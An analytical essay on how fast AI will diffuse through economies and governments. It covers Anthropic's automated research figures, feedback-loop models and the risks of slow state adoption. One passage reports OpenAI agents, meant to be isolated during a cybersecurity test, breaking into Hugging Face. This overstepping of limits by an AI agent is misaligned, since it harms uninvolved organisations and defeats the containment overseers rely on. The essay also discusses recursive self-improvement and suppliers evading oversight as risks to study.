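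But faster coding speeds up only part of a software engineer's job. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up about a third of the work, with the rest spent deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If an agent did the coding and debugging instantly, the job would still take two-thirds as long, so the engineer would be at most 1.5 times as fast. A larger speedup would require AI to help with the rest of the work too.

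### Is a billion users fast diffusion?

ChatGPT's rapid growth is the obvious objection to the second premise. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, about one in seven people worldwide. The internet took until about 2005 to reach a billion users, more than a decade after the public web appeared.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", since access is a poor measure of how much people use AI or what they use it for. Their guide gives the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after the first of these came out, less than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

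This figure supports their case less well than it first appears to. It comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that less than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers used a thinking model each day. Within days of GPT-5's launch, these shares had risen to 7% and 24%, because the new version chose automatically when to think. Millions of people began using a more capable system without learning anything. So a change to the product can sometimes remove an obstacle that looked like slow human learning.

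Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in two months but took about another year to reach 200 million. They took this as a sign that the early growth came from curious people trying something new. That was a reasonable reading in 2025, but weekly users doubled in about ten months to reach 200 million in August 2024, and have kept doubling at about the same rate since. This can't continue much longer, because two more doublings would take the number past half the world's population. Further diffusion will then have to come from people using AI for more of what they do.

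The two sides disagree even about current use. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The two surveys asked different questions, and a doctor who uses a chatbot to check a drug interaction could be counted in the 76% but not the 12%.

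ChatGPT's weekly user numbers are good evidence that regular use of a technology, not just access to it, can spread to a billion people in a few years. They aren't evidence that institutions can change that quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

### Can AI do the work of adapting?

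To support the third premise, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on their earlier list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most use simple statistical methods that are decades old. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they treat this as a decades-long delay in adoption, caused largely by concern for safety.

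Institutions may also be slow to adopt new models because the new ones predict little better than the old. Salganik and colleagues (2020) asked 160 teams to predict how the lives of children in several thousand American families would turn out. The best machine-learning models did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. If complex models add so little, a court isn't falling behind by keeping its old one.

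Alexander makes a different criticism in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, whereas the most aggressive ones will determine the pace. A hospital has to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its staff before it uses a sepsis alert, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. He cites studies in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week.

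This explains how AI gets into safety-critical workplaces so quickly, but it is weaker evidence about safety-critical decisions. A caseworker can ask a chatbot about a claim without anyone noticing, but couldn't hide letting it award benefits. Steve Newman, in *Lab vs. Life*, suggests that bold startups or lightly regulated countries might out-compete careful ones, much as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. But Uber's passengers could choose it over a taxi, whereas a disability claimant can't switch to another provider if the ministry is slow.

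The most important difference between AI and electricity, which Newman also describes, is that a sufficiently capable AI might adapt itself to a job that people would otherwise have to restructure. Electricity couldn't redesign a factory, but such an AI could convert our ministry's old case records, draft the new procedures and train the caseworkers. The AI Futures Project also expects superintelligent AI to help cut red tape.

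The same reply disputes the lesson Narayanan and Kapoor draw from the slow development of driverless cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If AI could learn from as little experience as a person does, it would need far fewer trials before people could trust it.

So adaptation to AI need not take 40 years just because electrifying factories did. But AI can't shorten every step by thinking faster. Narayanan's keynote gives the example of medicine, where developing a treatment can require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years of trials. Our ministry would have to wait for the legislature to decide who may sign an award, and then for enough appeals to show whether the new decisions were sound. AI also has to be very capable before it can manage the rest of the adaptation, so its help can't do much to speed up the adoption of weaker models.

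### Could the transformation begin in one sector?

The fourth premise might fail if a single industry could transform the economy before the others had adopted AI. Suppose an industry does a share s of the economy's work and AI makes it k times as productive. If people still want the same mix of goods and services, total output can rise to

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times its old level. For an industry with 5% of the work (s = 0.05) and a tenfold gain (k = 10), this is 1.047, an increase of just under 5%. Even if k were infinite, the increase would only be about 5.3%, because the other 95% of the work would take as long as before. This is the same arithmetic that limits the software engineer.

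Narayanan and Kapoor add that when a task is automated, its price tends to collapse and people move on to work that machines can't do yet. An industry that AI makes very productive may therefore account for a shrinking share of the economy.

The Industrial Revolution began in a few industries, such as cotton, but the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found that growth in the British economy as a whole stayed modest for decades. So a transformation can start in a few industries, but it won't necessarily be quick.

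The formula would mislead if the industry's output made everyone else more productive. Research is the main example, which is why automated research inside AI companies matters so much to the fast forecasts. The fourth premise therefore holds for most industries, but it doesn't rule out a rapid transformation that begins with research.

### Is "diffusion lag" an excuse for weak AI?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on his podcast, thinks people blame slow diffusion for what are really failings of the models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls this explanation "cope".

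Patel compares AI with a new employee. Companies routinely hire people, although they can't be sure who is good and each newcomer takes months to learn the job. An AI system that was really like a human worker could read all of a company's files in minutes and learn everything its other copies had learned. Once one copy worked well, the company could run as many more as it liked. Firms would therefore adopt such workers faster than they hire people, and would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. Since they don't, Patel concludes that the models aren't good enough.

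Patel thinks today's AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objects that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every job contains hundreds of such small tasks. A person can learn each task from a little feedback, while today's AI might need a separate training programme for each.

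The argument is surprisingly strong for government. Our ministry has to interview and vet every human caseworker separately, but it would need only one security approval for all copies of an AI caseworker. Even if that approval took six months, it would probably be the quickest way to add a thousand caseworkers. The AI caseworkers could also use the same screens, files and appeals procedure as the human ones, so the ministry wouldn't have to rebuild its casework first. Unlike the electric motor, which was a poor direct replacement for the steam engine, a truly human-like AI worker would by definition be a good replacement for a person.

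The law would still be an obstacle. A ministry can authorize a new employee to sign decisions and can dismiss one who abuses that authority, but it can't do the same with software until someone changes the rules. Radiology also doesn't fit Patel's view well, because Narayanan notes that demand for radiologists keeps growing even though no one has identified a capability at which they outperform AI. But radiologists may do many small things that nobody has thought to test.

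Patel's financial argument has weakened since he made it. He wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low, given that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning about $30 billion a year between them, so if wages total, say, $30 trillion, the gap was three orders of magnitude. In August 2026, Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. On those figures, wages are less than 300 times the two companies' revenue. Patel had expected AI revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, and these two companies reached the bottom of that range about four years early.

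Patel and Narayanan both doubt that AI will transform the economy in the next few years, but for nearly opposite reasons. Narayanan says that today's models already have the potential to transform it, and that this potential is "not gated by capability". Patel, as summarized in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, denies that today's models would be economically transformative if all progress stopped. If AI companies never released another model, Narayanan would expect decades of growing benefits, while Patel would expect far less.

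Part of the disagreement is about words. If an agent unpredictably fails three times in ten, Patel would say it lacks a capability, while Narayanan would call its unreliability a barrier to adoption. In either case, a ministry can't make the agent more reliable by speeding up procurement.

Even if Patel is right, slow adoption only shows that the models people could buy weren't yet like human workers, not how long the missing capabilities will take to develop. Patel himself expects AGI within a decade or two.

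### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei accepts that diffusion takes time but expects it to be much faster than in the past. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, he said that the technology had improved exponentially, about as he had expected. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that when Patel put the "cope" argument to him, Amodei replied that adoption is fast but "not infinitely fast", and that even a very good model has to be sold.

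His main evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing about tenfold a year and reached $9–10 billion in 2025. He guessed that this growth would start to level off during 2026. Reuters's figure of $65 billion is roughly seven times the 2025 figure, so if it is right, growth hadn't levelled off by the end of July. Another two years of tenfold growth would take Anthropic's revenue to $6.5 trillion, more than Japan's annual output. Its growth therefore has to slow a lot by 2028 unless AI changes the economy drastically.

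In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argues that change can only happen so fast because experiments take time, some data don't exist, and laws and habits stop people from using what they have. He expects very capable AI to find ways around many of these limits, though not immediately. He thinks it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

He obviously benefits if people believe they will soon need his product. Revenue is also a poor measure of how widely AI is used, because a few software companies can spend huge sums on it. Still, his position fits the spread of chatbots and coding agents better than a forecast of uniformly slow diffusion does, while Narayanan and Kapoor's position is a better fit for adoption in benefits systems and hospital procedures.

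### Which kind of delay does slow adoption support?

Slow adoption could delay new capabilities if AI companies needed wide use of their models to improve them. Narayanan thinks they do, because models have already learned what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing. But the companies can learn from whoever uses their products. Our ministry's caution deprives them of experience with disability claims, but they still get experience with code from other users. Slow adoption could also leave the companies short of money for computing power, but their revenue has grown too quickly for this to be a serious constraint so far.

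Anyone who expects capabilities to arrive late therefore needs other evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible in many tasks. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This weakens the claim that trained people are near the limit, but it doesn't quite refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

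The case for late economic effects is much stronger. These effects depend on adoption by millions of organisations, most of which have done little more than give their staff a chatbot. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which is critical of Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It argues that this isn't the most important question. The case for late effects assumes that AI remains a tool, because the human-like AI workers Patel describes would remove many of the obstacles to adoption.

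A country's whole economy has to adopt a technology before the average worker becomes more productive, but a few units can be enough to change a war. Maven, for example, mattered in Iran even though few of the Pentagon's staff use it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it has "unique dynamics", so their analysis isn't evidence that AI will be slow to change warfare. Slow adoption is a reason to expect late effects from AI that needs new aircraft, missiles or doctrine, but not from software that analysts can add to a targeting system they already use.

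### What should each side expect by 2028?

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen from the *AI 2027* team. They agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would still look basically the same early that year. By strong AGI they meant AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. None of the five would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

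They also thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that tests how well AI learns unfamiliar rules. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under its standard conditions and 99.9% with extra features that OpenAI had designed. Both sides expected results like these, so high scores can't settle their disagreement.

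Another part of the statement already looks too cautious. The five didn't expect AI to make scientific discoveries independently by early 2029, but in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Mathematics doesn't need a laboratory, so the manuscripts are weaker evidence about medicine or physics.

The agreement about timing has since broken down. In the joint statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI. A year later, the AI Futures Project moved to its 2027 forecast for a superhuman AI researcher. The table entries for Patel and Amodei are inferences from their arguments.

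| | Expected by the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Better models and more users, but people still do most of the work and few organisations have reorganised | Strong AGI in wide use |
| AI Futures Project | AI that outperforms the best human researchers, even if most ministries don't use it | AI companies still need their human researchers |
| Patel | Higher revenue and some progress on learning on the job, but most office work still needs people | Firms hire AI workers in large numbers without special training for each job |
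| Amodei | Very capable AI, with software firms well ahead of governments in using it | Very capable AI that hardly anyone uses, or that everyone adopts at once |

The predictions in the first two rows can both come true. Narayanan said in his keynote that an AI company might build a system that creates its own successor within a year, and that this wouldn't suddenly put everyone out of work.

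## Could AI transform the world before institutions adopt it?

Ministries, hospitals and armies may take decades to reorganise around AI. AI could transform the world sooner if AI companies automated their own research, if AI did much of the work needed to adopt it, or if the people who already use it changed conditions for everyone who doesn't. Some of these routes would mainly change the economy and others the balance of power. I count either as a transformation here.

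### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

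Claude is very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic's real training runs haven't sped up nearly as much, since the speedup on this test depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

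Anthropic also had Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was 0% if the stronger model did no better than its supervisor and 100% if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

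Claude's judgement is harder to assess. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often help a researcher who is going wrong, but someone still has to notice the mistake.

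In September Anthropic began to publish an index of how much of its AI research and engineering Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4 Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work had reached AL5. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't necessarily equal its share of the progress.

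OpenAI has published less. It said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That figure measures OpenAI's use of these models but not the benefit it gets from them.

### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

Until recently Anthropic's own answer was cautious. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers, and hadn't crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In September it still reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Its technical reports had suggested that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, according to Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*

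METR's study, which strongly influenced the November forecasts, gives better evidence of a lasting change. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 probably allows for uncertainty that a statistical interval leaves out, such as whether the benchmarks measure the right things. An estimate of 1.9 hardly contradicts Anthropic's September finding, and METR also had data on unreleased models, one of which didn't finish training until the autumn.

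METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply started increasing its training computing power faster. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also found AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly to the most important stages of training without human help. People still ran the research, and most of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it.

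| Figure | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Anthropic's records | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Staff produced 4 times as much with Mythos Preview | Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff in March | People tend to overestimate this |
| Claude leads 26% of AI research and engineering | Ratings by Anthropic's own models | Share of work isn't share of progress |
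| Staff are 12 times as productive with the best internal model | Informal polls and interviews, reported by METR | Self-reported |
| Models improve 1.9 times as fast | METR's analysis of Anthropic's data | Covers only what benchmarks test |

The last two rows can be reconciled. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A twelvefold gain on a little under half of the work, with no gain on the rest, would have the same effect. Experiments still take time to run, however quickly someone writes the code. The staff are probably exaggerating as well.

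### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. In their model this happens if

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is about 1, because algorithms became roughly three times as efficient each year while the companies' research effort also roughly tripled. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes the third term about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if the middle term is above about 0.15 (1/6.5). To reach that threshold, a model that scores one point higher on the index would have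 to increase research effort by about 15%.

To estimate the real increase, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the beginning of that period there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. If it had made them four times as productive by the end, the gain per point was

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9%. They concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

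The 9% may be too high, because the fourfold gain is also self-reported and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely overstated. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the current figure could be higher. In METR's later polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about twice as productive as Claude Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. If they are right, that doubling clears the 15% threshold unless the newer model scores more than about 4.5 points higher. I wouldn't conclude that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, since these polls were informal and research effort includes computing power as well as people. But the September estimate could already be out of date.

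Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR (2026)). The measured speedup doesn't settle whether one will happen either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be fast without self-amplifying feedback.

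A self-sustaining acceleration could also be too narrow to transform much. Only the capabilities that help with AI research would speed up further AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues think these could improve rapidly, along with mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while AI gets better at messier work much more slowly. The gains might still spread to messier work, for example if the automated researchers invented a way for models to learn on the job.

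The loop may also run out of easy improvements. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

The same arithmetic applies to a ministry. Suppose our ministry needs 24 months to approve its claims software, six of them for paperwork. If AI does the paperwork ten times faster, the paperwork takes 0.6 months and the total falls to 18.6. Speeding up the paperwork alone can't bring the total below 18 months, because the other steps still take that long.

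To go lower, the ministry has to speed up other steps or change the rules. Suppose the other 18 months consist of six months of technical testing and 12 of waiting for money and official decisions:

| Change | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 24 months |
| AI does the paperwork ten times faster | 18.6 months |
| AI also does the testing ten times faster | 13.2 months |
| New rules cut the wait to two months, without AI | 14 months |
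| New rules, with AI for the paperwork and testing | 3.2 months |

AI and new rules save far more time together than either does alone. AI also makes the existing rules a more obvious target for reform, because the 12-month wait for money and decisions is half of the original 24 months but more than 90% of the 13.2 months that remain after AI has sped up the other steps.

But someone has to rewrite the rules, and AI can't make a legislature vote sooner. Anthropic accepts in its essay that more intelligence can't bring an election forward.

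In the *AI 2027* scenario, governments suspend their rules across whole economic zones, and the real Pentagon has a board that can waive requirements that aren't in a statute. Rules can change quickly in both cases, but people in government have to choose to change them. Suspending or waiving rules therefore speeds up adoption, but institutions still have to agree to it.

Anthropic is a good test of how far AI can remove obstacles to its own adoption, because it has no public procurement rules and has strong reasons to use its own models. Even there, faster coding created a backlog of code for people to review. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before anyone merges it, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. So AI can reduce some of the backlogs it creates. Anthropic could make that change on its own authority,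 whereas a ministry might need a new regulation before it could use software to check benefit awards.

### What can AI do to institutions that don't use it?

A ministry can decide not to use AI, but it can't stop other people from using it. If claimants start using chatbots to write appeals, the ministry may receive three times as many, each longer and better argued than before, and its caseworkers will have to read them all.

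GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Anthropic attributes the strain on GitHub's capacity to AI-written code. A ministry facing a similar surge would probably have more trouble keeping up, because it can't add trained caseworkers nearly as quickly as GitHub can add computers.

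Cyberattacks are the clearest case of AI affecting an institution without its consent. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security programme, the model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic says the hard part of cyber defence is now fixing flaws fast enough, not finding them. This leaves a ministry with an outdated case database exposed, because an attacker with a similar model needs only one unfixed flaw.

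AI agents have also attacked organisations that had nothing to do with their work. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face uses a lot of AI, but the agents could have broken into a company that used none.

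New firms built around AI could put pressure on older competitors. A new insurer has no old records to convert or staff to retrain, so it avoids much of the work that makes integration slow. If it takes customers from older insurers, AI spreads through the industry even if those insurers never adopt it. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000, though this is partly a forecast. A new insurer would also still need a licence, capital and customers willing to switch.

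A rival state can impose much larger effects. If one country's armed forces integrate AI well, its opponents have to deal with the consequences even if they have barely begun to adopt it themselves. Some government still has to adopt AI first, and budgets, training and cautious generals can slow it down. But the balance of power can change as soon as the fastest government succeeds. Cunningham and colleagues add that during an acceleration, a small difference in technical skill between companies or countries could become a large difference in power.

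AI can harm institutions that haven't adopted it more easily than it can benefit them. A hacker can shut down a ministry's database without the ministry's help, but nobody outside the ministry can make it decide claims faster. AI's effects on these institutions could therefore change who has power, or do a lot of damage, much sooner than they could make most people richer.

### Does advanced AI need feedback from real use?

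Steve Newman raises a more basic objection to a fast transformation in *Lab vs. Life*. He asks whether a company can develop AGI "in an ivory tower", as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, or has to learn from real use, as Narayanan and Kapoor think. He gives the example of Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at each other, which Waymo's engineers presumably didn't think to simulate.

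Much of the knowledge an AI system needs is also kept as trade secrets or held only by experienced staff who have never had to explain it. Our caseworkers may know that one hospital's letters always understate back injuries. A model can't learn this from the internet, and the ministry's privacy rules may stop an AI company from seeing the letters.

Newman suggests two replies that people with short timelines might make. The first is that some skills, such as coding, are well suited to development in a laboratory, and a lot of evidence now supports this. The second is that an AI that became extremely good at those skills might acquire general abilities it could apply elsewhere, though this is still mostly a guess.

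In AI research, the real use happens inside the laboratory. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. When they fail, Anthropic finds out immediately and can use the failure to improve the next model. Some of the models that METR studied had no users outside the company, although they benefited from what Anthropic had learned from earlier products. An AI company evidently doesn't have to release each model before it builds a better one.

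Even in AI research, results from small tests can fail to hold in real use, as happened when Anthropic moved a safety experiment to full-scale models. The problem should be worse in work that AI companies don't do themselves. The answer to Newman's question therefore depends on the kind of AI. A company can probably build a superhuman programmer without help from any ministry, but it would struggle to build a good disability caseworker without that help.

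### Chips, power and permits

An AI company can do without government customers, but its data centres need land, a connection to the electricity grid and a steady supply of chips, and governments have a say over all of these. A slow permit office can therefore hurt the company more than a ministry that is slow to buy, because a permit delay can leave a data centre full of chips without power, while a slow ministry only loses the company a sale.

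How much a shortage of computing power matters depends on whether better algorithms can make up for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If a million automated researchers share the same computers, most of them will be waiting to run their experiments. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, likewise expects "data and compute bottlenecks" (*RSI Is the New AGI*).

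Better algorithms may also need larger computers to be useful. In another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best ideas help only in very large training runs, a company that can't build bigger data centres will gradually get less from its research.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would slow Anthropic over the next year, which is evidence against an immediate limit. However, Anthropic's computing power kept growing during the acceleration. METR found that this growth hadn't sped up, but that doesn't show what would happen if it stopped.

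Local opposition has already affected data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that opponents got at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. The industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on such projects, so the loss is serious but not crippling. In August 2026 Texas, which has been one of the most attractive states for data centres, paused approvals for connecting them to its grid.

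A pause like that doesn't affect data centres already running, and companies can build in other states or countries. It would matter far more if many governments imposed one. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If it stopped growing for six months and then returned to its old pace, companies would have about 55% of the computing power they would otherwise have had, and they would stay half a year behind their old schedule until they found a way to build faster.

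Institutions can control the inputs AI needs much more easily than they can adopt AI. A grid operator can delay a data centre just by not answering its application. The slowness of public institutions is therefore weak evidence that AI companies can ignore the state. The company in *AI 2027* avoids such delays because the government wants it to win.

### Which routes are plausible?

The claim that AI speeds up its own adoption has the least evidence. AI should save some time, but I know of no measured case in which it greatly shortened a government approval, and the Pentagon has released no results from its pilot.

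The evidence for automated research is much better, though most of it comes from one company. Automated research directly affects AI capability, but a model used only inside Anthropic doesn't change the economy or win a war. The quickest route to those effects is probably through an institution that has already done the slow work of integrating AI. The military spent years building Maven, but Claude went from its first use at the Pentagon to supporting a war in about a year. A much more capable model could be used in the same role if the Pentagon and the supplier agreed on terms and engineers could test it quickly enough. A rapid change in the balance of power is therefore plausible even if most government departments never use anything more advanced than a chatbot.

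Transforming the economy quickly is harder by any of these routes. New firms could do this in software and other lightly regulated work, where customers can switch easily. Elsewhere they would need permission, physical equipment or time to earn people's trust, and better AI researchers don't directly provide any of these.

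## Is slow government adoption a safeguard or a danger?

If AI can change the balance of power while most ministries still use it to draft letters, slow adoption could do good or harm. It might keep unreliable software out of benefit decisions and weapons, or it might leave officials unable to deal with companies and rivals that use AI well. Which is more likely depends on the task and on whether a government is slow to use AI or slow to oversee it, which people often treat as the same thing.

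### The case for adopting sooner

Vaintrob makes the fullest case that slow adoption is dangerous. She expects AI to cause problems faster than officials can understand them, and to add to their existing work. For example, if companies hand important decisions to AI agents, a regulator without AI tools may not be able to tell what the agents are doing. Agencies need to prepare before a crisis because it takes time to hire and vet experts, train staff and update systems.

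She also worries about who gains power. Companies that integrate AI well could earn huge profits and spend some of them on lobbying, with AI's help. They could also use their position as suppliers to evade oversight. Power could shift within the government too, even if nobody intends it, because an office that can handle more work tends to take on more responsibility. In the US that office would probably be in the Pentagon, which has got further with AI than most civilian agencies.

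Finally, she thinks slow adoption now makes hurried adoption more likely later. Pressure to automate builds until, after a scandal or an attack, agencies are ordered to do it and skip the tests. By then the models will be more capable, and so more dangerous when they fail. Fewer companies may be selling them, which would give the government less bargaining power.

### Collapse or a late rush

Vaintrob fears two outcomes. The first is a collapse of state capacity, in which the government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective and easy to exploit. If claimants' chatbots tripled the number of appeals, our ministry would still be open, but it might take years to answer them. To prepare for this, she suggests building substitutes for the federal government, such as independent auditors who could act on its behalf, and working directly with AI companies on safety.

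In the other outcome, the government adopts AI slowly until a crisis, then rushes to integrate very capable systems. She would prepare teams of outside experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice, and tools they could deploy quickly. *AI 2027* describes such a rush, with officials relying on Agent-5 within a month or two of its completion.

The Pentagon has already rushed AI adoption on a small scale. It launched GenAI.mil hastily, and a month later Hegseth accepted "imperfect alignment" in a memorandum for the sake of speed. New leaders who wanted to move faster were enough to cause this rush. No disaster preceded it, and the Pentagon had not neglected AI for years, since it had been developing Maven since 2017. So a government that adopts AI early may still rush later, and Vaintrob herself concedes that steady adoption could make officials want more automation than they can safely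 handle.

### Can a government be both fast and careful?

Vaintrob warns against simply rushing adoption. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could use them to access sensitive data or quietly influence decisions. Officials who rely on AI may get worse at overseeing the companies that supply it. An agency might also use AI where it isn't reliable enough, and an automated military process could escalate a conflict. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own.

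She therefore prefers measures that help with both speed and safety. The table lists the main ones and the most plausible way each would help.

| Measure | Why adoption gets faster | Why it gets safer |
|---|---|---|
| Hire and train technical staff | Agencies can choose and install tools themselves | They can check what suppliers tell them |
| Let one agency reuse another's security approval | Nobody repeats the same paperwork | Reviewers have more time for new risks |
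| Separate low-risk uses from high-risk ones | A drafting tool avoids a heavy review | Strict rules apply where mistakes do most harm |
| Modernise data systems | Software can read the files it needs | The agency can control what the software sees |
| Build closed test environments | Staff can try AI agents early | Failures don't reach the public |

These are mostly good ideas, but they cost money and need experts that agencies lack. Her advice on safeguards may be more useful. She argues that agencies drop burdensome rules in a crisis, when they need them most, so governments should concentrate on a few strong safeguards and automate them as far as possible. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, for example, would have much less reason to waive an automatic check that takes an hour than a review that takes six months.

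### Would using more AI make a government better at regulating it?

When Vaintrob posted her paper for discussion, one reader objected that a government that depends on AI will be reluctant to restrict it. He compared AI to Microsoft Office, which the government would find very hard to ban even if it proved dangerous. An AI company whose software decided benefit claims would be even harder to regulate, because suspending its model would stop the payments. Vaintrob replied that suppliers would have even more influence over a government with no experts of its own, or with only one supplier.

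The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic offers some support to each of them. Officials tried to get rid of Claude even though it was part of Maven, so dependence didn't stop them from acting against a supplier. But the military was still using Claude weeks after the President's order. A regulator that had to take an unsafe model out of service would face the same problem, and might need to remove it faster.

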